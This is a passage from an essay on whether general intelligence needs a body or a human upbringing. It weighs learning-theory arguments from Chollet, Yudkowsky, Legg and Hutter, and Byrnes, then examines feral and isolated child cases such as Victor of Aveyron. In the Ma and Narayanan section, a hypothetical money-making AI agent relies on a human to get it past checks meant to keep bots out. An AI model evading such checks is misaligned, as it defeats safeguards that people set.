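| Piaget | The infant's own actions, then shared language | Needed to develop |
| Varela, Thompson and Rosch | A living body active in its world | Part of what thinking is |
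| Brooks | Constant sensing and acting | Needed to operate, and the right place for engineers to start |
| O'Regan and Noë | Exploring with the senses | Part of what perceiving is |
| Barsalou | The brain's systems for sensing and moving | Part of what concepts are, though inside the brain |
| Vygotsky | Speech and guidance from others | Needed to develop |
| Tomasello | Shared attention and close copying | Needed to develop, on top of an evolved ability |
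| Henrich | The knowledge of a whole community | Needed to develop and to operate |
| Heyes | Social experience that builds the tools for learning | Needed to develop |

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise Block's objection against the claims about parts, which they say mistake causes for constituents. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. The bending depends on the air but happens only in the strip. Thinking might likewise depend on the body at every moment and still happen in the brain.

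A good reply needs a test for what counts as part of a system. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) start from the living body as a system that continually produces and maintains itself. Enactivists count a process as part of such a system if it helps sustain the system's other processes and they help sustain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Sunlight helps sustain a plant but is not part of it, because nothing in the plant keeps the sun shining. But some diving insects trap a bubble of air in their hairs, which works as a gill for as long as they hold it there, so the bubble can count as part of the living system.

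By this standard, the bending happens in the thermostat's strip, but the regulation of temperature happens in a loop of air, strip, switch and heater. Looking around a room is a similar loop, because what people see guides their eyes and where their eyes go determines what they see next. Mental arithmetic with the eyes shut seems more like the bending. So Adams and Aizawa are right that dependence alone proves nothing, but their opponents have a reasonable case about perception and a weaker one about abstract thought.

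### What each tradition predicts

If children build their ideas of objects and space by acting, as Piaget thought, a child who has never been able to move should be late to understand that hidden objects still exist and poor at spatial reasoning. The actions Piaget's account begins with include eye and mouth movements, so only near-total paralysis would be a clear test. Barsalou's theory suggests a narrower loss, mainly in concepts such as kicking and carrying. Vygotsky and Tomasello would expect fairly normal thinking as long as people talked to the child and found some way for the child to answer.

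In O'Regan and Noë's account, a blind child can still learn about shape, size and distance through touch, which follows its own rules, but should not know how things look from different places. They cite a boy of about thirteen, treated for blindness in the eighteenth century, who could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. Cultural accounts suggest another difficulty, which is that a blind child cannot see what others are looking at. Words and the ability to infer what others think might therefore develop late, then catch up once conversation takes the place of shared gaze. Studies of people born without sight or limbs test several of these predictions.

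A child without language should still have the practical intelligence that Piaget described, and be able to search, use tools and plan a route. Vygotsky's theory predicts that the child would have difficulty with long plans, self-control and abstract categories. Heyes's theory predicts that the child would also be late to understand that people can hold false beliefs, because children learn about minds partly by hearing others talk about them.

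The two traditions differ most over what to expect of a child raised without people. If thinking is built mostly from bodily action, a child who has roamed a forest should return with a sound grasp of objects, space and physical causes, and lack mainly the concepts that come with speech. Enactivists would expect a deeper change, because they count dealing with others among the basic activities of a mind, but they do not say how large it would be. Tomasello would expect roughly an ape's understanding of the physical world and very little grasp of what people mean or intend. None of these theories implies Chollet's stronger claim, that such a child could never learn afterwards, unless there is also a critical period.

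## The case that general learning needs no particular body or upbringing

Chollet's critics accept that a mind needs something to learn from to become intelligent. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical writer on the subject, himself included, who thought problem-solving could happen independently of an environment. He denies that a general learner needs one specific kind of body, culture or childhood. In his view, it needs data and a world regular enough for past data to be a guide to the future. Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Piaget and Vygotsky observed, because both studied how human children learn, not what any possible learner must have.

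Yudkowsky argues that people could work on the Moon, though evolution had not prepared them for it, because the Moon resembles the Earth at a deeper level. For instance, an electron measured there has the same charge each time. In a universe where each measurement was unrelated to the last, people would be helpless. However, the astronauts had grown up among people on Earth, so their success shows how far a developed human mind can adapt without showing what it needed to develop.

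### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. To see how the theorem works, suppose the world consists of three coin flips, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Someone who has seen two heads knows that the sequence is either HHH or HHT, but these are still equally likely. Any rule for guessing the third flip will therefore be right half the time on average.

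The same thing happens with longer sequences and with tasks such as labelling pictures. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces the problem to the assumption that every possible labelling is equally likely. Under that assumption, the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about new ones, so the theorem, though true, describes worlds in which there is nothing to learn.

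One way to measure the patterns in real-world data is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million heads in a row, but the shortest program for a typical random sequence is about as long as the sequence itself. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real data sets, by contrast, compress well, and that neural networks also favour simple patterns. This preference is useful even far from a network's original purpose. In networks designed for images, for example, it also suits tables of unrelated data.

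*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption absurd when applied to real situations. But part of Chollet's point still holds. A learner with no prior learns nothing, so every successful learner must expect some kinds of pattern more than others. In practice, a prior might need to be as detailed as a human baby's, with its expectations about hands and faces, to be of any use.

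### Three ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky's coin example shows how much a learner can achieve with a much weaker prior. Laplace's rule of succession applies to a coin that may be biased by any amount. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next flip is heads. After four heads and no tails, the probability is 5/6, which leaves a 1/6 chance of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about two thirds.

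Yudkowsky compares this rule with two others. One always gives heads a probability of 73%. The other regards every sequence as equally likely, so it says 50% even after a thousand heads in a row. A simple penalty makes the comparison exact: one point if the rule gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two points for 1/4, three for 1/8, and so on. These are the total penalties over 100 flips, where lower is better:

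| Result of 100 flips | Always 73% | Laplace's rule | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads, 27 tails | 84 | 87 | 100 |
| 7 heads, 93 tails | 179 | 41 | 100 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 117 | 103 | 100 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by only three points on the coin it was made for, and loses by 138 points on a coin that rarely lands heads. When the coin is fair, Laplace's rule does slightly worse than the rule that never learns, because it adjusts its predictions to chance runs in the early flips. Yudkowsky concludes that a general learner may have to give up some performance, but that the loss can be small.

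Laplace's rule also misses patterns in the order of flips. If a coin keeps repeating the sequence HTT, the rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, whereas a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. Yudkowsky therefore ranks a person as more general than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule as more general than the predictor fixed at 73%. He means that the more general predictor does well in more of the kinds of environment that the real world is likely to produce, even if it doesn't win in every imaginable world.

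The coin example refutes the claim that no method can be more general than another in any useful sense. It does not show how much experience a mind needs, because a coin's bias is a single number and a child has to learn vastly more. Yudkowsky points out that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot, and that a machine might do in three days what takes people three decades. This is fair, but the mathematics does not show that a mind needs only a little experience either.

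### The most general learner in theory

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a far more general method of prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every binary digit of its length, so a program of 10 digits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 digits. The method discards any program whose output conflicts with the data, and the remaining programs vote on what comes next, according to their weights. In symbols, the total weight behind a sequence x is:

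M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. The method predicts the flip after x by comparing M(xH) with M(xT). It can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program could produce, including HTTHTT and the digits of pi.

No real computer can carry out this method, because some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can identify them all. The weights also depend on a reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Yudkowsky says that this choice has at most a bounded effect on how much evidence the method needs. A program for one machine also works on another if a translator is added, so its length grows by at most the length of the translator. But the translator may be long, and Yudkowsky himself warns elsewhere in his reply against assuming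 that something is harmless because it is bounded.

In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. They defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent π. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other would score 0.1125, while an agent with the opposite results would score 0.075.

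Nobody can calculate the full score, because K is uncomputable. The choice of reference machine is also a bigger problem here than in prediction, where evidence can eventually correct a predictor that began with odd weights, because nothing corrects the weights in a measure of intelligence. If the machine's shortest programs happened to include chess, a chess program would score very high. So the formula doesn't remove Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that someone has to decide how much each environment counts.

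Legg and Hutter define an agent as something that receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, and they leave open what carries those signals. They show that intelligence can be defined coherently without mentioning a body or a childhood, but their formula does not prove that intelligence needs no body. Solomonoff's ideal learner could do without a body or a childhood because it has unlimited computing power, whereas a learner with limited power needs stronger assumptions or better teachers.

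### Whether people are general learners

AI researchers disagree about whether humans are general learners, and so about whether they could be proof that general learning is possible. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a December 2025 argument between LeCun, a Turing Award winner, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said that human generality is an illusion and gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and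 data.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answered for LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks.

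The point about limits is a good reply to Hassabis, since "enough time and memory" could mean more than any brain will ever have. The argument about energy is weaker, because a child who could learn any of several thousand languages only puts effort into the ones she hears. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building machines that adapt quickly and can learn to outdo people at anything important, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by generality. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "general" means, and neither side's argument depends on a particular body or upbringing.

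The structure of the brain may be better evidence. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views. One is that the brain is a collection of evolved mechanisms, each with its own narrow kind of learning. The other is that most learning comes from a single general method, which would explain why the cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks so similar throughout. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the second view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that together form a roughly uniform learning algorithm with random initial settings. He adds that the instructions for a brain must fit in a small genome, and that humans have had little time to evolve since they separated from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design produced farming, science and rockets.

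Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, so his description is partly a guess about what neuroscience will find. The inventions are also ambiguous evidence. Henrich would say that societies produced them over thousands of years, and that no brain could have produced them alone.

### Learning to use an octopus's body

Yudkowsky applied the coin example to Chollet's thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 73%, in which case it would never adapt to eight arms. Or it might be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also predicts 73% at first but changes with new evidence. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, it would predict 13%, and after ten thousand, just under 8%. In that case, the brain's strong expectations about its body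 would delay learning but not prevent it.

He regards this as an empirical question, but not a very important one. People at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. But a pilot has already had a human body and a childhood, so learning to fly doesn't show what a newborn brain could do in an octopus. If human ancestors had often found themselves in random bodies, their descendants would probably be good at adapting to them. Engineers could also train a system on many simulated bodies until it could quickly learn a new one.

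### What a need for upbringing can show

In his reply about feral children, Yudkowsky accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that human children cannot develop normally without other people. He compares this to kittens needing light to develop normal vision. This does not mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Genes probably supply much of it.

He explains the need for light by evolution. If something is present in every environment a species lives in, genes that rely on it do no harm, so they tend to accumulate. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, for example, but human ancestors lost the ability, probably because their food always contained enough. Scurvy in sailors is evidence that people need to eat vitamin C, but not that animals in general do, or that it is difficult for a body to make.

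Children have nearly always grown up among people, so human brains may have come to rely on company in the same way. Yudkowsky suggests that if a tenth of ancestral children had spent their whole childhood in darkness, people would probably have evolved to develop vision without light. For example, the eye might have produced simple shapes to help the brain wire itself. There was no selection pressure to solve this problem, so the lack of an evolved solution is no evidence that one is impossible. Engineers might also find solutions that evolution could not reach, just as they build cars with wheels although no animal has wheels for limbs.

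This is a good objection to the argument that intelligence needs an upbringing because human children need one. It is less useful for working out what an upbringing contributes. Company might only set off a process that the genes have mostly specified, or it might supply the content of thinking itself, as Heyes believes. Yudkowsky says that a deprived child's failure cannot show how much information the environment supplied. By the same reasoning, it cannot show that the amount is small. Words and numbers, at least, certainly come from other people. An engineer who wanted a machine to have such things without an upbringing would need another source, such as a store of text or the machine's own trial and error, which was enough for the program AlphaGo Zero to master Go.

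### Brilliant people and feral children

Byrnes wrote that if scientists had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, simulations based on it could do everything a human cortex can do, including inventing new sciences. A commenter on the post mentioned feral children and replied that a human brain is useless for such work without about 5 to 15 years of training, most of which requires adults' active help. A correct simulation might therefore do nothing interesting at first, and this wouldn't prove the theory wrong.

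Byrnes replied that bright, eager people do not need to be pushed through school, and can teach themselves mathematics or engineering with a library or the internet. The commenter agreed, but said that these people had still learned language and much else by imitating adults, and had used books written by others. The commenter knew of several brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had been feral children.

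Byrnes then changed his wording to say that people could turn a correct theory into simulations with all these abilities, and agreed that someone would have to provide a suitable training environment, which he did not expect to be hard. He roughly guessed that it would be enough to have a simulated world where the system could move around and stack blocks, plus free use of the internet, especially YouTube. In the post itself, he guesses that such a system might go from random settings to the level of an adult human in a couple of weeks.

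The remark about brilliant feral children is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose one person in a thousand is brilliant and history records a hundred feral children. Even if life in the wild did no harm, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them was brilliant. The number who reached ordinary ability after years of teaching would be more informative.

But the commenter was right about the main point, and Byrnes's own proposal illustrates it. A machine that learns from YouTube has no parents and no childhood in the usual sense, but it has a vast supply of human speech, teaching and example. Byrnes's stronger argument is that children who meet no grammatical language will create one, as he says happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. But those children had each other, so they too were unlike a child alone in a forest.

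### Grounding without a body

The philosophical argument concerns grounding, which is whatever ties symbols or internal states to the things they are about. Someone who learned Chinese only from a Chinese dictionary would know how the words relate to one another, but not what any of them refer to. Supporters of embodiment often say that a body makes this connection. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that something other than a body can make it.

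They treat an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction need grounding. Language models can predict text from its statistical patterns alone, but motivation requires some states of the world to count as better than others. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, and learning from experience requires knowing whether the result was an improvement. A digital environment with consistent rules could supply all of this, so they conclude that a body is not necessary.

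Their example is a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. It aims to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell small programs, compare what each activity earns and do more of whatever pays best. A website's response to the model's actions would connect the model's symbols to something outside them.

The four-part definition may assume the conclusion. Ma and Narayanan chose the four properties by examining five established definitions of intelligence, none of which mentions a body. But three of the five come from psychologists writing about people, who all have bodies, so the psychologists had little reason to mention one. Ma and Narayanan also leave out physical intuition, such as a feel for how things fall or fit together, because they say an agent in a digital world does not need it. Someone who regards such intuition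 as part of intelligence would reject the definition.

Ma and Narayanan's account of motivation is the most disputable part of their argument. They treat survival as one difficult goal among others, and say that an algorithm that cares about nothing could still be intelligent. Enactivists such as Thompson think that things matter to a mind because it belongs to a living body that has to keep itself alive. A chess program has motivation if that only means ranking outcomes, but probably not if it means having something at stake. The conclusion follows from the definition chosen, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

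The treatment of causes does not assume its conclusion in the same way. An agent might have needed muscles and skin to learn what its actions do, but there is no obvious reason why it should. O'Regan and Noë's engineers learned to control their scrambled vessel by pressing buttons and watching lights, and a program can do much the same when it changes a file and runs it. In both cases the learning comes from interaction, though others have credited it to the body.

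Even so, the imagined agent still depends partly on bodies. A cooperative human, who only follows instructions, transfers its money and gets it past checks designed to keep bots out. The agent's language also came from people with bodies and upbringings. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

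## Children reported to have lived in the wild

Chollet claimed that children who spend their first years in the wild cannot learn to speak or behave like other people after they return. A case supports this claim only if the child lived without people from an early age, had a healthy brain to begin with, and failed to learn despite good teaching. Most reports don't establish all three, usually because nobody who knew the child beforehand came forward.

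In the eighteenth century, the Swedish naturalist Linnaeus listed about ten children reported to have lived in the wild. Time's *Mowgli's Sisters*, an article about a case from Bengal, mentions 22 cases that anthropologists gave some credence, in which wolves, bears, leopards and other animals reared children. The French surgeon Serge Aroles later spent four years looking for archival evidence of every case reported between 1304 and 1954. He concluded in 2007 that only one was authentic, although he thought it biologically possible for a she-wolf to nurse a child.

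### The wolf girls of Midnapore

Most of the evidence for the Bengal case comes from Joseph Singh, an Anglican missionary who ran an orphanage in Midnapore. Singh wrote in his diary that in 1920 he and some helpers took two girls from a wolves' den. He named them Amala, who was two at most, and Kamala, who was about eight. They went on all fours, howled at night, ate raw meat and knew no words. Amala died the following year. Kamala lived until 1929 and learned to walk upright, though badly, and to say a few words.

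Arnold Gesell, a leading child psychologist at Yale, believed the story and wrote a book about it, *Wolf Child and Human Child*. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, Kamala had reached only the level of a three-year-old when she died at 17. The Spectator (1977) quotes Gesell as having "no doubt whatever" that a wolf had adopted the girls, but agrees with another psychologist, Wayne Dennis, who suspected a hoax.

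There were good reasons to doubt Singh's account. In 1926, he told a newspaper that a man who lived in the jungle had given him the girls, and only later said that he had rescued them himself. He also needed money for the orphanage, and the anthropologist who published his diary sent him 500 dollars in royalties. *Wolves, humans and a new moral order of life* (Risan, 2025) describes the inquiries that followed. The sociologist William Ogburn went to Bengal in 1951. In the report he published with Nirmal Bose in 1959, he confirmed that the girls had existed but found no proof that they had lived with wolves.

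Aroles argued that Singh wrote the supposedly daily diary after 1935, that the photographs of girls on all fours show two other children who posed in 1937, and that Singh beat Kamala to make her perform for visitors. He also thought Kamala had Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that disrupts brain development, mostly in girls.

Risan believes that the story is largely true. He obtained the notes of Charles Maclean, a writer who interviewed 41 people in the 1970s, 17 of whom had had direct contact with the girls. Four of these interviews, and one from 1951, support Singh's account of the capture. Risan also objects that Aroles doesn't compare the photographs to show that they are of different girls. He adds that neither girl seems to have had the small head that often goes with Rett syndrome.

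So Singh was not quite the only witness, but Maclean's interviews took place more than fifty years after the capture, when the story was already famous. Even a perfect account of the capture would not show how long the girls had been in the den or what they were like before that. Kamala may have learned slowly because she had lived with wolves, because of an existing disability or because of her treatment at the orphanage, and the evidence cannot separate these causes.

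### Peter, Kaspar Hauser and Memmie Le Blanc

Peter the Wild Boy was found in a field near Hamelin, Germany, in 1724. King George I brought him to England, where he lived for about sixty years and never learned to say more than a few words. His failure to learn despite decades of human company is weaker support for Chollet than it first appears. The naturalist Johann Blumenbach, who investigated the case in 1811, reported that Peter still had a scrap of shirt around his neck when he was found, so he had probably not been away from people for long. In 2011, the geneticist Phil Beale suggested that Peter had Pitt-Hopkins syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes severe learning disability and usually prevents speech. Beale relied on a portrait and written descriptions, so the diagnosis is uncertain, but it would explain Peter's lack of speech even if isolation played no part.

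Collections of feral-child cases often include Kaspar Hauser, who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828 at the age of about 16, although he was not a wild child. *Wolf-children and feral man* (Singh, Hauser and colleagues, 1966) reprints the jurist Anselm von Feuerbach's account, in which someone had kept him in a dungeon since early childhood. He soon learned to talk, read and write. If the story were true, it would be powerful evidence that a child can recover from long isolation. Rejecting it just because he recovered would be circular, but it is doubtful for other reasons. It came from Hauser himself, and he could already walk, say a few sentences and write his name when he arrived.

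Aroles accepted only one case, that of Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, whom villagers captured at Songy, in north-eastern France, in 1731. He concluded from archives that she was born in 1712 among the Meskwaki, a Native American people, came to France in 1720 and lived wild between the ages of nine and 19. She learned to speak French, and later to read and write. Jean Itard, in *On the Education of a wild man* (1801), thought she did well because she had the company of another girl in the woods. Aroles's dates suggest a simpler explanation, that she had spent about nine years among people and already had a language. Her case shows that a person can learn a great deal after ten years in the wild, but not that she could have done so without her earlier upbringing.

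### Victor of Aveyron

Itard, a young physician at the Institute for the Deaf in Paris, taught the best-documented wild child. In 1799, three hunters caught the boy, who was naked and about 11 or 12, in the woods of Lacaune in southern France. He escaped from the widow who was looking after him and spent a hard winter in the mountains, then walked into a house near Saint-Sernin. Saxe says in *The Forbidden Experiment* that farmers got to know the boy during this time and fed him in their houses during the day, before he disappeared again at night.

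*Nature's Experiments, Society's Closures* (1997) ranks Victor among the best-authenticated cases of children cut off from language, though Aroles rejected his case too. Many people saw him after his capture, but his earlier life is mostly guesswork. Villagers said they had seen a naked boy running away from people more than five years before. He had 23 scars, some apparently from animal bites, and another on his throat that looked like a knife wound. Itard estimated that Victor had been alone for nearly seven years and that someone had abandoned him at four or five, perhaps after trying to kill him.

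Philippe Pinel, the most eminent French specialist in mental illness, examined the boy and thought he probably had an incurable mental disability. The boy's eyes wandered, and he ignored loud noises and music. He would not open a door or climb on a chair to get food. Pinel thought the boy closely resembled disabled children he had observed at the Bicêtre hospital. Others supposed that the boy's parents had recently left him in the woods because of his condition.

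Itard replied that a healthy child who grew up alone would look just like the boy Pinel described. He was right, so the description couldn't settle the question either way. The scars, the boy's dislike of clothes and beds, and the villagers' reports were good evidence that he had lived outdoors for years, but not that he was healthy when he first went there.

His behaviour is more informative. He barely reacted when Itard fired a pistol near his ear, but he turned at the sound of someone cracking a walnut, so he could hear but ignored most sounds. After six weeks in society, he was shelling beans, throwing out the bad ones, filling the pot with water and feeding the fire with the empty pods. Itard once teased him with a Leyden jar, which gives electric shocks, until the boy was trapped at the end of a sofa. The boy then took Itard's wrist and put it on the jar's metal knob, giving Itard the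 shock.

A boy who could do this was probably not as severely disabled as Pinel thought, but he may have had a narrower disability. He rocked back and forth, insisted that every object hang on its usual nail, and led people by the hand to what he wanted. The psychologist Uta Frith has suggested that he was autistic, which would fit both his practical skill and his lack of speech.

#### How Itard taught him

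Most details of Victor's education come from the 1806 report in Itard's *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l'Aveyron*. Itard believed that ideas come from the senses, so he trained each sense separately. To train hearing, he blindfolded Victor and taught him to distinguish a bell from a drum, then fainter and more similar sounds. He then assigned each of the five vowels to a finger, which Victor had to raise when he heard that vowel. Victor slowly learned to tell the vowels apart, but he enjoyed the game so much that he laughed and raised all his fingers at once. Itard hit Victor's fingers with a drumstick. Victor cried, and from then on he was so afraid of making mistakes that he could take a quarter of an hour to answer. Itard tried the exercise again several times over the years but could never overcome Victor's fear.

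Victor did better at reading. In 1801, Itard was delighted when Victor arranged metal letters to spell *lait*, the French word for milk. Itard later noticed that Victor spelled the word only when he could see the milk. When Itard took the cup away in the middle of breakfast and locked it in a cupboard, Victor did not spell the word, so he was not using it to ask for anything.

Itard started again with simpler objects, such as a pen, a key and a knife, each on a card with its name. Victor learned to match them, and then to fetch an object from another room after seeing its name. At first he forgot the word on the way, so he ran to get there sooner. Later he could fetch four things at a time without hurrying, and he checked them against the list before handing them over.

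Itard once secretly locked the front door of his apartment, so that Victor could not go to his room, and asked him for things that were also in the study. Victor could not find any of them, not even a book in front of him. Itard despaired until he realised that Victor thought "book" meant only the book in his room. When Itard produced an identical copy, Victor picked it up at once. He then made the opposite mistake and called a newspaper and a notebook "book". Another time, Victor brought a razor when Itard asked for a knife, and learned the difference by trying to cut bread with it.

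He also learned adjectives and verbs. After Itard had labelled two books "big" and "small", Victor correctly used the same labels for two nails. Itard also gave him written pairs of a verb and a noun, some of which made no sense together. Asked to "tear stone", Victor broke the stone with a hammer. Asked to "cut cup", he dropped the cup and broke it. Asked to "eat broom", he ate a piece of bread. He treated each pair as an instruction whose parts he could change, which required more than a trained response to each word.

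#### Imitation and speech

Victor had great difficulty with imitation. When Itard first gave him a piece of chalk, he did not try to copy what Itard drew. Itard had to begin by teaching him to raise his arms, sit down and open his hand when Itard did. After this, Victor could copy a line, and within a few months he was copying words. He later wrote them from memory to ask for what he needed.

Yet Victor could solve problems on his own. Itard once showed him a holder for pieces of chalk too short to grip. A few days later, in his own room, Victor made one from an old kitchen larding needle and some thread. This roughly fits Heyes's theory, which predicts that an isolated child should be able to work things out alone but find it hard to learn by copying. Autism can also make imitation difficult, so Victor's case is only weak support for her theory.

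Itard's greatest failure was in teaching Victor to speak. Victor pronounced *lait* ("milk") and picked up *Oh Dieu* ("Oh God") from Madame Guérin, who looked after him, but he used them as exclamations. For more than a year, Itard had him copy movements of the face, lips and tongue, but Victor produced only a few shapeless syllables, and Itard gave up. He believed that the ability to imitate speech weakens after early childhood, which is close to the modern idea of a sensitive period.

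Victor's failure to learn to speak has other possible explanations. If he was autistic, he might not have spoken even with an ordinary upbringing. Itard had also made him afraid of listening exercises and concentrated on speech, the form of language Victor found hardest. Victor was surrounded by deaf pupils who signed, but Itard apparently never tried to teach him their language. Victor communicated well by gesture without any lessons. To ask him for a comb, Itard only had to ruffle his own hair and show Victor his head. Someone who knew how to sign might have taught him more.

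Itard thought that Victor's education would always be incomplete and that his mind had developed slowly and with great effort. But he also said that Victor could exchange thoughts with other people, enjoyed being useful and was ashamed of his mistakes. When Madame Guérin's husband died, Victor set the husband's place at the table as usual. When he saw her distress, he cleared the place and never set it again. WRLC's *Victor (Wild Boy of Aveyron)* says that Itard stopped teaching Victor after five years and that Victor lived in a woman's care until he died at about 40.

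### Recent cases and the years before the wild

Most of the information about recent cases comes from journalists and carers, so the ages in this table are approximate.

| Child | Age when human care ended | Time in the wild or with animals | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Mishukov, Russia | 4 | 2 years with dogs | Quickly relearned language, went to military school and served in the army |
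| Traian Căldărar, Romania | 4 | 3 years, perhaps with dogs | Was doing well in third grade five years later |
| Oxana Malaya, Ukraine | 3 | 5 years with dogs | Speaks fluently and works on a farm, but has some intellectual impairment |
| John Ssebunya, Uganda | Uncertain | 2 years with monkeys | Speaks, and has competed in the Special Olympics |
| Saturday Mthiyane, South Africa | 4 | 1 year with monkeys | Still could not talk at about 17 |

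The children with about four years of human care mostly did well, and most of them presumably had some language before they left. Oxana had less care and was away for longer, but she still learned to speak. The dogs lived on her parents' property, however, so she was not completely isolated. Reports of John's case give inconsistent dates, since they describe him as a toddler when he lost his parents and about seven when he came back, but say he spent only two years with the monkeys.

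Saturday Mthiyane, the child Chollet chose as his example, is the exception. If he spent only a year with monkeys, he must have spent most of his first five years among people. Given how well Ivan did after two years in the wild, one year is unlikely to have prevented Saturday from learning to speak over the next 12 years. An existing disability or severe neglect at home seems a better explanation. He may instead have been with the monkeys for much longer than the reports say, but in that case nobody knows enough about him to use him as evidence.

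### Disability before abandonment

In 1949, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss extended Pinel's suspicion to wild children in general. He argued that most of them had probably been disabled from birth and that their parents had abandoned them for this reason, so people who blamed the wild for the disability had confused cause and effect. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim argued something similar about Amala and Kamala in 1959. As Risan explains, Bettelheim thought that the girls behaved like autistic children and that their parents had left them to die. But he also believed that cold mothers caused autism, so on his theory the girls had been damaged by their upbringing before they reached the forest, rather than born disabled. Researchers have since rejected this theory of autism, although his comparison of the girls' behaviour with autism does not depend on it.

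An example with assumed numbers shows how large the effect of existing disability could be. Suppose that 2% of children are severely disabled and that parents are 20 times as likely to abandon them as other children. Out of 100,000 children, 2,000 are disabled and 98,000 are not. If parents abandon one in 1,000 of the children who are not disabled, they abandon 98 of them and 40 of the disabled children. Disabled children then make up 40 of the 138 abandoned children, or about 29%.

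If half of the other abandoned children later learn to speak and none of the disabled children do, 49 healthy children and 40 disabled children never speak. About 45% of the silent children were therefore disabled from the start. In total, 89 of the 138 children, or 64%, never speak, even though a healthy child in this example has a 50% chance of learning. So most of the wild children on a list could have stayed silent even if a healthy child had a good chance of learning to speak.

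One serious objection from Lévi-Strauss's critics is that a severely disabled child could hardly survive alone in a forest. If disabled children are only a quarter as likely to survive until somebody finds them, their share falls to about 9% of the survivors and 17% of those who never speak. But some children may have survived because they spent much less time alone than the stories claim, as Peter's shirt suggests, or because people fed them.

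Another reply is that parents abandon children for many reasons. Philippe Folliot says this in his preface to Itard's reports but gives no examples. In recent cases, the reasons have included alcoholism, violence and murder. But the parents of Andrei Tolstykh, a Siberian boy who grew up with dogs, reportedly neglected him because he had problems with speech and hearing. Lucien Malson, whose survey of the cases opens *Wolf Children* (Malson and Itard), saw them as strong evidence that even basic human abilities need a social setting to develop. Itard's answer to Pinel supports Malson to some extent, because isolation can make a healthy child look disabled. Neither side can identify which children were healthy to begin with, except perhaps in a few cases such as Le Blanc's and Ivan's, and those children learned to speak.

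The record is also biased towards failure for a reason unrelated to disability. A lost child who soon starts talking can say where home is and may never become famous, but people write books about a child who stays silent.

Even Victor learned to dress himself, lay the table and saw wood, so wild children can learn at least some of the ways other people behave. Whether they can acquire language is harder to judge. Victor learned to use written words but not to speak, and he probably never mastered grammar. His case is equally consistent with a sensitive period for speech and with a disability, and one boy taught by one teacher is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

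Wild children are also a poor test of what happens to a person with no upbringing, because a baby cannot survive alone. Any child who returns from the wild must have had human care in infancy, unless an animal cared for them, and nobody has reliably shown that this has ever happened. Children whom adults fed but shut away from almost all contact can be a closer test, and doctors and courts have often recorded how they lived.

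## Children confined and isolated at home

Children confined at home have better-documented lives than children found in the wild. Nobody knows who Victor's parents were or what he was like as a baby. But agencies in Pennsylvania had records of a girl called Anna from the age of three weeks, before her mother hid her in an upstairs room. According to records from a Czech children's home, twin boys were developing normally at 11 months, before their stepmother locked them in a closet and a cellar. In California, doctors examined a girl known as Genie several times before her father confined her. After the rescues, psychologists tested these children repeatedly, and a court heard evidence about how the twins had lived.

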